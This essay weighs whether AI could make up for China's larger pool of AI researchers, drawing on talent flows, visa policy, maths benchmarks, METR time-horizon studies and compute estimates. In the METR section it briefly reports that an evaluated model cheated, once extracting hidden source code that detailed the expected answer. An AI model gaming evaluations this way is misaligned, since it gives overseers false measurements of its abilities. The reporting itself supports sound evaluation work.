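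These companies can also use research from China without employing the people who did it. Kaiming He and his colleagues developed residual networks, a design that made very deep neural networks practical to train, at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing. Nature found that their paper was the most cited of the century, 凤凰网 reports, and its central idea is used in nearly every generative AI model, including ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. Kaiming He is now a professor at MIT and also works for Google DeepMind. American companies also benefit if more good Chinese papers appear at NeurIPS. Their exclusive advantage comes from unpublished know-how, capital and compute.

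The Carnegie Endowment study describes the result as a cycle in which an American laboratory releases the best model and a Chinese open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download) soon nearly matches it. So having a majority of conference authors hasn't been enough to put China ahead, though it may help explain why Chinese companies stay so close despite having less compute.

### Could the United States close the gap with people?

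In this sample, the gap is 660 people, far smaller than the fourfold difference that Lin inferred from population, and the United States could close it without AI. Keeping more of its own graduates wouldn't be enough, because it already keeps 89% of them and only 155 work abroad. Immigration has a larger effect, because each researcher who chooses the United States over China lowers China's total and raises the American one. If 330 (8%) of the 4,056 China-trained researchers who work in China had gone to the United States instead, the two countries would be level.

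Most elite AI researchers in the United States took their first degree abroad. About 36% took it in China, slightly more than the just over a third who took it in the United States. Among researchers working in China, 97% took their first degree there. The sample includes 2,300 researchers in the United States who took their first degree in another country, compared with 118 in China.

News reports often express this as a ratio of 30 to 1. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) says that for every 30 Chinese AI researchers in the United States, only one person had moved the other way. The ratio was 46 to 1 in 2022, but a few people moving can change it a lot, because the figures imply only about ten US-trained people working in China in 2022 and about forty in 2025. The fall is therefore weak evidence that Americans are warming to China.

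### Who stays and who goes home

Most Chinese AI researchers in the United States stay there. Sheehan and Zhuang followed up the 100 people in MacroPolo's 2019 sample who had undergraduate degrees from China and were at American institutions. By 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese institutions and three had gone elsewhere. The ten who moved to Chinese institutions were unusually influential. Two founded companies, two took leading roles at large technology firms and five became professors at top universities. One of the founders, Yang Zhilin, studied at Tsinghua and then did a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon. His company, Moonshot AI, makes the Kimi models that many American start-ups now use.

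The Carnegie study compares only a person's first degree with their present workplace, so its data would not distinguish Yang from someone who had never left China. China's 69% retention rate therefore includes both returnees and people who never left. The Economist's figures allow a rough estimate of each group's share. *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*, published by City AM, reports that about three-fifths of China-trained authors also went to graduate school in China. Of Chinese authors with a foreign graduate degree, 28% had returned by 2025, up from 12% in 2019. Returnees from foreign graduate schools would then account for only about 11 of the 69 points.

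Most of China's success in keeping talent therefore comes from people who never left for graduate school, so the United States has no chance to retain them. A study from the Hoover Institution and Stanford reaches a similar conclusion. *US chases AI talent abroad as China strengthens its homegrown pipeline* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that China now produces researchers on frontier models who have never trained, worked or published abroad, so the United States can't close the gap through visa curbs or export controls alone.

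China has also made returning more attractive. Its Qiming Plan offers salaries of more than 700,000 yuan (about $100,000), generous research grants and help with housing, according to La Nación. InfoCom's *Η Κίνα ξεπερνά τις ΗΠΑ στην απασχόληση κορυφαίων ερευνητών AI* (2026) reports that Ma thinks pay in China's AI industry has come fairly close to Silicon Valley levels. The same article describes rules that let the government stop citizens from leaving China for months or years if they break export controls in ways that threaten national industrial or technological security. Some returnees told The Economist that the United States still offered a stronger research environment, and others complained of fierce competition and long hours in Chinese companies. In general, though, they thought jobs, interesting work and being near family outweighed these drawbacks.

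### American visa policy

American policy has made it harder to close the talent gap by recruiting people. A proclamation Donald Trump issued in May 2020 keeps out some Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support "military-civil fusion", China's policy of sharing technology between civilian and military bodies. In 2025, Purdue University withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students, most of them Chinese, after lawmakers asked it to document researchers' links with institutions in China.

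Hiring foreign workers has also become more expensive. In September 2025, Trump imposed a $100,000 payment, initially for one year, on many new petitions for H-1B visas, the main route for skilled foreign workers. A year later, his administration had proposed a fee of $103,265 on new H-1B visas, according to Stan. A leading AI company could pay that for a researcher it badly wanted, but universities and small start-ups, where today's elite researchers often began their careers, often couldn't.

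The Carnegie figures probably don't show the full effect of these changes yet. Many researchers in the sample decided to study or work in the United States years ago, as EdexLive's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* points out. Ma and Yang suspect that visa restrictions and the growth of China's AI industry are already keeping more Chinese researchers at home, but their data can't separate the two effects. In The Washington Post, Ma called for the United States to revoke the 2020 proclamation. Revoking it looks like one of the easiest ways to narrow the gap, although it could let in some military-linked researchers and wouldn't make working in China less attractive.

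### How long training takes

Training more Americans would take much longer. Somebody who began a first degree in autumn 2026 would finish it around 2030 and a doctorate around 2035, after the five-to-ten-year window that Tomás B. gave on LessWrong had ended. Investing more in American high schools, one of the measures Sheehan and Zhuang recommend, would take even longer to produce researchers.

China awarded about 1.7 million first degrees in science and engineering in 2020, compared with about 500,000 in the United States, according to 凤凰网. In the Carnegie sample, China trained 4.3 times as many authors as the United States did. So immigration could close the small gap in where researchers work within a few years, but the gap in where they come from would take at least a generation to close, if it closed at all.

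China's lead in training may still grow. The *China AI Atlas*, a website still in alpha, identifies 164 Chinese-affiliated AI researchers who finished a doctorate in 2015 and 1,480 who finished one in 2025, counting only those who have published at major conferences since 2020. Recent graduates are more likely to have published since then, which explains part of the ninefold rise but probably not all of it.

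### The people who would build AGI

In the talent argument, AGI is the remedy for a shortage of top people, but the United States needs top people to build AGI. A shortage severe enough to need that remedy may also prevent the United States from building AGI first. If the United States does have enough AI researchers to win, then the talent gap isn't decisive in the field that matters most.

The objection is good, but it doesn't defeat the argument. A few thousand researchers with a great deal of compute might be enough to build the first AGI, while matching a rival in every branch of science and engineering would take hundreds of thousands of exceptional people. The United States could have enough people to build AGI but too few to compete across all of science. The talent argument then becomes a bet, as it was for Tomás B., that the United States can build AGI with a small group of researchers,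 most of whom trained abroad, before China's larger pool has its full effect. The number of people required could fall further if AI systems take over part of AI research.

This version of the argument depends on the United States keeping its Chinese researchers. About 1,250 people in the Carnegie sample took their first degree in China and work in the United States. If all of them moved to China, China's lead would grow from 1.2:1 to 2.4:1. A government that wanted to reach AGI first because it feared China's talent would have a strong reason to admit more Chinese researchers. A visa policy that keeps them out worsens the talent shortage and reduces the chance of building the AGI meant to offset it.

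## Can AI do the work of top researchers?

AI can make up for a shortage of top researchers in the United States only if it can do their work. Research takes at least four abilities: solving a set problem, carrying out a whole project, choosing what to study, and producing a result that other experts accept. By late 2026, AI was extremely good at solving set problems in mathematics. The evidence for the other three abilities is weaker, and much of it comes from AI companies describing their own work.

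### Solving a set problem

Mathematics offers the clearest evidence because a computer can often check whether a proof is right. The research institute Epoch AI runs a test called FrontierMath, whose hardest level, Tier 4, consists of research-level problems with known answers. According to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), by the technology site QbitAI, the best model solved about 5% of the 50 problems when Epoch launched the tier in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems, then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch declared the tier saturated because its problems could no longer distinguish between the best models.

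Problems with known answers can't show whether AI can discover anything new, so Epoch AI also built a test from unsolved problems, which it introduced in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). The mathematician Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems, and Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester catalogues them. According to Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Bloom selected 68 of the 652 still open in August 2026 for their interest and difficulty. A solution to any of them had to be worth a paper in a high-level journal. Models must write their proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

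In the official test, Astra solved two problems and four other models solved none. Astra's total rose to five after Epoch gave it more attempts and bigger budgets. By 29 October, people and AI systems together had solved 17, according to the benchmark's results page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of those solutions came from a single OpenAI release on 6 October. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI gave an unreleased model roughly 4,000 problems and published 722 manuscripts, organised into 372 families of related results.

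| Attempts | Problems | Effort | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, official Erdős test | 68 | Up to $300 and 72 hours per problem | 2 (3%) |
| Astra, all of Epoch's attempts | The same 68 | Over $220,000 in total | 5 (7%) |
| Anyone, by 29 October 2026 | The same 68 | No limit | 17 (25%) |
| OpenAI's unreleased model | About 4,000 | Usually about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing per result | 372 families (about 9%) |

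Even 3% is impressive for problems that no mathematician had solved. The official score may also understate Astra's mathematical ability, because writing a proof in Lean can take far more work than finding it. An earlier OpenAI model's solution to another Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary language and 1.2 million lines in Lean.

Repeated attempts helped less than one might expect. Astra solved one problem on each of six attempts, costing $47 to $271 each. Its 172 attempts on most of the problems it never solved produced no solutions. The jump after OpenAI's release suggests that a better model helps more than running the same one repeatedly.

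OpenAI's 9% is harder to interpret, because outsiders don't know how difficult the 4,000 problems were. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants the company to publish the failures too. The best results are still extraordinary. In The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026), Alex Kontorovich, mathematics chair at Rutgers University, said one proof would earn a human "an instant Fields Medal", one of the highest honours in mathematics.

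AI already performs at the level of top talent on some set problems. But mathematics suits it unusually well, because a proof needs no laboratory and a computer can give the model instant feedback, whereas a chemist or an aircraft engineer has to wait for an experiment.

### Carrying out a research project

A research project usually starts with a vague question. Researchers have to turn it into experiments, build the tools to run them and decide what the results mean. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested whether AI agents could do this, using unpublished research questions from papers written for NeurIPS. Agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. A run on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same outcome.

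Two cases are too few to establish a failure rate, and both companies have since released stronger models. But the study does separate engineering from research, while figures about AI-written code tend to mix the two. An agent can write all the code for a project and still reach a conclusion that the people who know the question best won't accept.

The most widely cited measure of how large a task AI can manage comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR times skilled people on software tasks, has a model attempt them, and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to how long the tasks took people. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts it will succeed half the time.

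In simplified form, the model's odds of success on a task that takes a person *t* hours are (*h* ÷ *t*)^*b*, where *h* is the time horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls on longer tasks. If *b* is 1 and the horizon is 12 hours, the model has a 50% chance of succeeding on a 12-hour task and an 80% chance, or odds of 4 to 1, on a 3-hour one. A 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that people can trust the model to work unsupervised for 12 hours.

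METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, from 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, from August 2025. That increase is too large for any plausible measurement error to explain. The newest figures are much less certain. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it got a horizon of 11.3 hours if it counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. In one such attempt, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

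The statistical uncertainty is also huge. METR's 95% confidence interval is 5 to 40 hours for the lowest figure and 13 to 11,400 hours for the middle one (less than two working days to more than five working years). Leaving out the cheating removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR considers none of the three figures robust, and concluded from other evidence that the model would not enable fully automated AI research.

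The results also depend on the statistical model. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting one mistake had cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without METR's assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. It found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as those taking 30 minutes, but that difficulty climbs steadily after that. Raising a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the early growth in time horizons may have been easier to achieve than METR's chart suggests.

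METR has since tried to fix the shortage of long tasks. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Some capabilities kept growing exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that required judgment than on coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

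### Choosing what to study

Erdős illustrates why this ability matters. Mathematicians have spent decades on questions he posed, and some of those questions led to whole subfields. AI has now solved several of his problems, but Erdős chose them and Bloom decided which were worth testing.

METR's November update provides the most direct evidence. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, which is part of its own research, and had its staff score the results. The staff considered none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR's staff may have demanding or idiosyncratic tastes, but so may the people who judge any junior researcher's work.

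Training probably explains part of this weakness. Developers improve models through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. That works well when a computer can check success immediately, as with code or proofs. But the value of a new research direction may take years to become clear, so developers have little to reward during training.

OpenAI's mathematics release may be a partial exception. Some of the questions were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that several mathematicians doubted anyone at the company would have thought of them and suggested that the model had posed the problems itself. OpenAI didn't respond to *Scientific American*'s question about this, according to Infobae. If the mathematicians are right, the model can at least produce questions that it can answer and that experts find surprising, but this doesn't show that it can identify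 which questions matter.

Good judgment also matters less when attempts are cheap. If a proof takes a few hours of computing, a company can try thousands of questions and keep whatever works. This approach could substitute for judgment in mathematics and some kinds of programming. It's much less promising in fields where each attempt needs a clinical trial or a new jet engine, which are also the fields where a large pool of scientists and engineers would help a country most.

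### Producing a result that experts accept

OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts within a day of releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces the withdrawals to one sign error, which broke an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two used. OpenAI also revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. These numbers are small for such a large release, but they reflect only the errors found so far.

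In late November, about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. Sutherland expects most of the manuscripts to turn out correct or fixable, but he thinks some proofs contain errors that may be serious. He worries most about the majority without Lean verification. Experts also have trouble reading the papers. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them AI garbage and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him.

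A Lean proof shows that a formal statement is true, but people still have to confirm that the statement and the argument match what the paper claims. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid motion that carries a $1 million prize. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof doesn't match the one in the paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean version does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

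Two mathematicians who had been working on Navier-Stokes, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denied this. If the mathematicians were right, the result would be weaker evidence of what AI can do without top researchers.

In October, OpenAI announced that its model had solved part of another of the million-dollar problems by proving the existence of Yang-Mills theory, a framework used in particle physics. The proof could be a historic achievement, but OpenAI has withheld the 1,147-page text while a committee of five physicists examines it, so only a small group can check it for now.

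Human experts have also contributed to the finished work. In August, OpenAI published ten earlier results, described in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. The company credits the mathematical arguments to its model, but its staff helped prepare the manuscripts and Lean proofs and took responsibility for their correctness. AI can now produce plausible proofs faster than mathematicians can digest them, so the experts' time becomes the bottleneck.

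### Does AI already speed up AI research?

AI research is the best place to look for evidence that AI can do the work of top researchers, because AI companies use their own models heavily. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index estimates the share of the company's AI research and development that its model Claude "leads". In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said this share had risen from under 1% in February to 26% in August. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

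The same month, in *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People direct the work and set priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) adds that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. "Intern" is a fair description of such a system, which is still far from matching top researchers.

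Both companies measured themselves, and both benefit from appearing to be ahead. METR's study of Anthropic is the closest to an independent check. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes how METR's researchers examined internal data and interviewed staff from August to October 2026. They concluded that, on well-defined tasks, Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

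METR attributed about 80% of this acceleration to AI use and was confident that faster growth in compute wasn't the cause. By that estimate, AI use alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast. But Anthropic's researchers mostly used AI as an assistant, and they told METR that AI working fully autonomously was not yet the main source of progress. In informal polls, employees estimated that the latest model made them up to 12 times faster, but METR treated these estimates as very weak evidence.

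Readers have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. METR also cautions that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the later acceleration.

Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data released by OpenAI and Google to argue that real work is messier than benchmark tasks, and that the real tasks AI can complete are much shorter than forecasts based on METR's charts imply. From June to October, the length of internal tasks that OpenAI's systems complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly than those forecasts predicted. His earlier article, *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), interpreted OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat.

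These findings conflict less than they seem to, because they cover different companies and different kinds of work. METR's estimate for Anthropic relies on tasks that are easy to check, while Naam looks at everyday work. AI could be improving twice as fast on benchmarks while its usefulness in messy projects grows slowly. Naam acknowledges using little or no data from Anthropic, which hasn't released comparable detail, so he can't rule out that the company is further ahead.

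The larger dispute is over whether the acceleration will sustain itself through recursive self-improvement, in which better AI speeds up the research that produces still better AI. Zvi Mowshowitz thinks METR's study suggests it will, and writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. METR saw no major obstacle to continued progress over the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that finding.

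After a single doubling of speed, progress could accelerate explosively or settle at a faster but steady rate. Suppose an improvement that used to take 12 months now takes 6. If the next takes 3 months and the one after that 1.5, progress explodes within a year. If each new improvement is harder to find and the extra help from AI only offsets the added difficulty, each one takes 6 months and progress stays steady. METR would need to see whether the speed-up keeps growing to tell which is happening, and it has barely a year of faster progress to study.

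### Which abilities does the talent argument need?

To replace top researchers, AI needs all four abilities, or at least enough of them that a country's scarce experts have little left to do. So far it has convincingly shown only the ability to solve set problems at the highest level, and mainly in mathematics. On projects, it does much of the engineering under supervision. Nobody has shown that it can reliably choose valuable questions, and getting its work accepted by experts still takes a lot of their time.

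If people still have to choose the questions and judge the answers, AI multiplies the output of top researchers instead of replacing them. If AI does a share *s* of a researcher's work almost instantly and the rest takes as long as before, the researcher's output rises by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − *s*).

| Share of the work AI takes over | Output per researcher |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 75% | 4 times |
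| 87.5% | 8 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

American AI would have to take over 75% of the work to offset the fourfold talent gap that Lin inferred from population, even if China had no such AI. If Chinese AI took over half the work, American AI would need to take over 87.5%. METR's estimate of a 1.7-fold effect at Anthropic is well short of fourfold, but it measures the pace of AI progress. That pace also depends on compute, so each researcher's output may have grown by more.

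By this arithmetic, the last few per cent of the work matter most. Raising the share that AI does from 98% to 99% doubles output, as much as raising it from 50% to 75%. AI that solves every problem it is given but leaves people a tenth of the work can raise their output at most tenfold, however many copies a country runs.

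## How large an AI workforce could each country run, and would it close the gap?

Copying a trained AI system is cheap, because the developer pays for training once and each further copy costs only the computing it uses. If AI could do the work of top researchers, a country's supply of that work would depend more on computing power and less on births, schools and visas.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, gave this idea its best-known name, a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He described a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to work alone for days or weeks and to use a computer as a remote worker would. He wrote that the chips used to train the model could then run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He expected chip clusters to be large enough for this by about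 2027.

Such a model would easily be good enough for the talent argument. In a second essay, published in January 2026, Amodei wrote that a country of geniuses might be "the single most serious national security threat" in a century and could arrive within one or two years (Fortune, 2026). He sells AI, so his dates deserve some caution. His claim about millions of copies is easier to check because it is mostly arithmetic.

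### Counting AI workers

A country's AI workforce is the number of human-equivalent workers its compute could run at one time. The simplest way to estimate it is to divide the compute available for running AI by the compute that one such worker uses.

Language models process text in tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. Suppose a country's chips can generate *T* tokens a day, the model needs *h* tokens to do what a person does in a working day, and a share *p* of its attempts succeed. Then:

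AI workforce = *T* × *p* ÷ *h*

This formula already accounts for speed. A copy that works ten times as fast as a person counts as ten workers, but it also uses ten times as many tokens a day. So a million of these copies count as the same workforce as ten million that work at human speed. Speed still matters when each step depends on the one before, because ten slow workers can't finish a long proof ten times as fast as one.

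The formula allows for failure through *p*. A model that succeeds once in four attempts uses four times as many tokens per finished task as one that always succeeds. This assumes that successes are easy to tell from failures, which is true of computer-checked proofs but not of most research.

Epoch AI did a similar calculation for OpenAI and GPT-5 in 2025, without a term for failure. It measured computing capacity in H100-equivalents, each equal to the processing power of one H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022.

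- OpenAI had about 480,000 H100-equivalents for running models, enough for around 10²⁵ calculations a day. At 100 to 600 billion calculations per token, that gives somewhere between 10 and 100 trillion tokens a day. ChatGPT's traffic suggested about 20 trillion, and Epoch settled on a median of 19 trillion.
- People think at about 380 words a minute, or some 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. Dividing 19 trillion by 240,000 gives about 80 million workers.
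- On software tasks that take a person an hour, GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens. A day's work would then take 800,000 to 8 million, which gives 2.4 to 24 million workers.

Combining the two approaches gave a median of 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. Dividing the same compute by an estimate of the human brain's processing power gives only about 100,000. These figures make Amodei's "millions" plausible, but the range is too wide to support any particular number.

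The 7 million were also far from geniuses, because Epoch counted only work that GPT-5 could already do. If GPT-5 failed at some harder kind of work 19 times in 20, the same chips would supply 350,000 workers for it, or none if it always failed. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation, treats the number of digital workers per task separately from the share of tasks that AI can do. Compute contributes to both, since developers also need it to train more capable models.

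The numbers have grown since then. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in one year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. In October 2026, Epoch AI wrote that the compute buildout could support more AI agents than the United States has workers.

### How much compute does each country have?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei why China and America can't both have a country of geniuses. Nothing in the formula prevents it, but the two AI workforces would differ greatly in size. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes an estimate, based on customs records, of where the world's AI compute has gone since 2022. The table shows it alongside two other measures of the American lead.

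| Measure | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of AI compute since 2022 | 72% | About 10% | 7 to 1 |
| Leading chip designer's output in 2026, in H100-equivalents | 23 million (Nvidia) | 880,000 (Huawei) | 26 to 1 |
| Capacity of one large data centre | Colossus 2, the world's largest | Horinger, 7% as large | 14 to 1 |

The 7 to 1 ratio is the best guide to what each country can run now. In May 2025, Epoch AI put the American share of large AI clusters at about three quarters and the Chinese share at 15%, a ratio of 5 to 1. The 5 to 1 and 7 to 1 estimates use different data, so they are weak evidence that the American lead has grown. The 26 to 1 ratio is a better sign of where the lead is heading, though Nvidia sells to the whole world and China also gets chips from abroad.

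Stanford's AI institute, HAI (2026), puts the world's AI compute at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch's country shares imply that about 12.3 million of these are in the United States and 1.7 million in China. If both countries used 44% of their compute to run models, as OpenAI did, and got the same number of workers from each chip, the United States could run about 79 million workers of GPT-5's ability and China about 11 million.

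These totals are as uncertain as the 7 million they depend on, and they are probably out of date, since Nvidia's expected output for 2026 is larger than Stanford's figure for the whole world. The ratio between the two totals is more reliable because, if both countries run similar models, the number of tokens per worker affects both totals equally and cancels out.

Nobody knows how much computing power an AI worker as capable as a top researcher would need. If it needed 100 times as much as Epoch's GPT-5 worker, the same chips would run about 790,000 such workers in the United States and 110,000 in China.

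Chinese companies may also need less compute per AI worker. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes how they have reduced their needs, for instance by storing a model's numbers less precisely, which can halve the memory that Alibaba's models use without making them worse. If Chinese models needed half as much compute per worker, the US could run 3.5 times as many AI workers as China, rather than 7 times as many. But China's developers publish most of their leading models, so American companies can adopt many of the same methods. Some of the apparent efficiency may also come from training on the outputs of American models.

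A national total also overstates what one developer could run. Epoch AI thinks that most AI compute probably doesn't go to the top AI companies. OpenAI had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in 2025, including those it used for training, or roughly an eleventh of the American total above. That is more than the twentieth Kokotajlo suggested on LessWrong, but it still supports his point about pooling, because China's 1.7 million would have exceeded OpenAI's total if the Chinese government could have brought them together. China may not keep that advantage for long, since the top companies' share of compute could grow a great deal within a few years.

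### Chips and export controls

China's main problem is making enough good chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the country's leading designer of AI chips, to produce 1.5 million of them in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million. On paper, Huawei's best chip has about a seventh of the processing power of Nvidia's B300. Google's chips add to the American lead. Broadcom, which supplies them, shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, more than twice the computing power Huawei is likely to produce all year.

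Huawei's output is limited most by its supply of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to the processor. If it used only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. If it also smuggled in ten times as much memory as it could get at home that year, it would still reach about 11%. American export controls also block China from getting the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. Epoch doesn't expect Chinese replacements until after 2030.

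These comparisons of processing power may exaggerate the gap in running AI, rather than training it. The speed of generating tokens often depends more on how fast a chip can read its memory than on its processing power. Nvidia's B300 reads 8 terabytes a second and costs about $40,000, while Huawei's 950DT reads 4 and may cost about $20,000, so the two could offer about the same memory speed per dollar. But the 950DT uses scarce high-bandwidth memory, and Epoch AI expects only about 320,000 of the chips in 2026. China's chip software is also bug-prone and poorly documented, according to Epoch AI, so Chinese developers prefer Western chips when they can get them.

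American policy on finished chips has changed more than once. Epoch AI found that official Nvidia exports to China paused after Washington tightened controls on the H20, and that Huawei became the leading source of computing power there, at least on paper. Washington then relaxed its controls on the more powerful H200. By early 2026, according to Brookings, Beijing had responded by limiting imports of American chips to favour its own chip industry.

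Large H200 sales could still narrow the American lead. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank that favours keeping the controls, calculated that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. An H200 has about the same processing power as an H100, so adding three million to the 1.7 million above would almost triple China's total and cut the American lead from 7:1 to 2.6:1, if nothing else changed.

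China also gets compute by smuggling chips and renting capacity abroad, which the controls don't stop. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of all China's compute, implying a total near 2 million, which roughly agrees with the 1.7 million figure. Epoch notes that American rules generally let Chinese companies rent compute abroad, subject to restrictions on end use and checks against sanctions lists. A Chinese AI workforce could therefore be larger than the chips inside China suggest, although Washington could tighten those rules.

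### Electricity

Electricity limits China much less than chips do. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts of power for its computing equipment, or about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. At that rate, 1.7 million H100-equivalents would need 3.6 gigawatts, excluding cooling. Running them all year would use about 0.3% of the roughly 10,000 terawatt-hours that China generates annually, so China has enough electricity to run inefficient chips if it can make enough of them.

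The United States generates less than half as much electricity as China and has far more chips to power. American data centres already use more energy than those of any other region, according to Stanford HAI. If new power stations and grid connections came too slowly, some American chips would sit unused. More efficient chips would help, and Nvidia claims that its Rubin generation does 5.4 times as much computing per megawatt as the one before.

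Both countries also depend on Taiwan, where TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip. A war or blockade there would hurt American plans, but Epoch estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States.

### If AI replaces top people

Hsu's contested extrapolation of test scores gives the United States 10,000 exceptional people and China 300,000, a Chinese lead of 30 to 1. Suppose each country also had a million AI workers, each able to do everything that one of these people does. If human and artificial talent simply add up, China would have 1,300,000 and the United States 1,010,000, and China's lead would fall to about 1.3 to 1.

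If China can run only 200,000 AI workers, its total is 500,000 and the United States leads by 2 to 1. That assumes a compute ratio of 5 to 1. At Epoch's ratio of 7 to 1, which favours the United States more, the United States would match China's total once it ran about 340,000 AI workers and China about 48,000. So on this assumption, today's compute lead could reverse even a very large talent gap, provided that AI at this level were cheap enough to run in the hundreds of thousands.

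*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), RAND's model of lasting economic leads, also adds human and AI labour together, but describes this as a limiting case.

### If AI needs top people

AI and people may instead be complements, so that each makes the other more productive. A simple model sets output equal to the square root of the product of the number of people and the number of AI workers. Doubling both then doubles output, while doubling AI workers alone raises it by about 41%.

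With a million American AI workers and 200,000 Chinese ones, the result is √(10,000 × 1,000,000) = 100,000 for the United States and √(300,000 × 200,000) ≈ 245,000 for China. China still leads by about 2.4 to 1, even though adding the same numbers of people and AI workers gave the United States a lead of 2 to 1.

Under the square-root assumption, the United States needs a lead in AI workers as large as China's lead in people, 30 to 1 here, to match China. Epoch's compute ratio of 7 to 1 would leave China ahead by about 2 to 1. But Hsu's method puts China's lead in people anywhere between 7 to 1 and 70 to 1, depending on the inputs, and at the low end the present compute ratio would be enough to close the gap.

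The square root also gives people and AI equal weight, and nobody has measured the right weights. A more general version is people^*w* × AI^(1 − *w*), where *w* is the weight on people. If the United States has 5 times China's compute and China has 30 times the talent, the United States moves ahead once *w* falls below about a third.

The number of top people could also set a hard limit on a country's output. If they still had to do a tenth of every project, America's 10,000 could complete only as much as 100,000 would without AI, and more than 900,000 of its AI workers would be idle. China has enough people to direct all 200,000 of its AI workers, so its total would still be 500,000, and it would lead by 5 to 1. The United States would draw level only if the share of work that people must do fell to 2%, and it would lead by 2 to 1 if that share fell to 1%.

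### The same sums for AI researchers

The Carnegie study traced 3,514 leading AI researchers in the United States and 4,174 in China. Several of the results change when these figures replace Hsu's.

| AI workers (US / China) | How people and AI combine | 10,000 v 300,000 people | 3,514 v 4,174 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | People only | China 30 to 1 | China 1.2 to 1 |
| 1,000,000 / 1,000,000 | Added | China 1.3 to 1 | Level |
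| 1,000,000 / 200,000 | Added | US 2.0 to 1 | US 4.9 to 1 |
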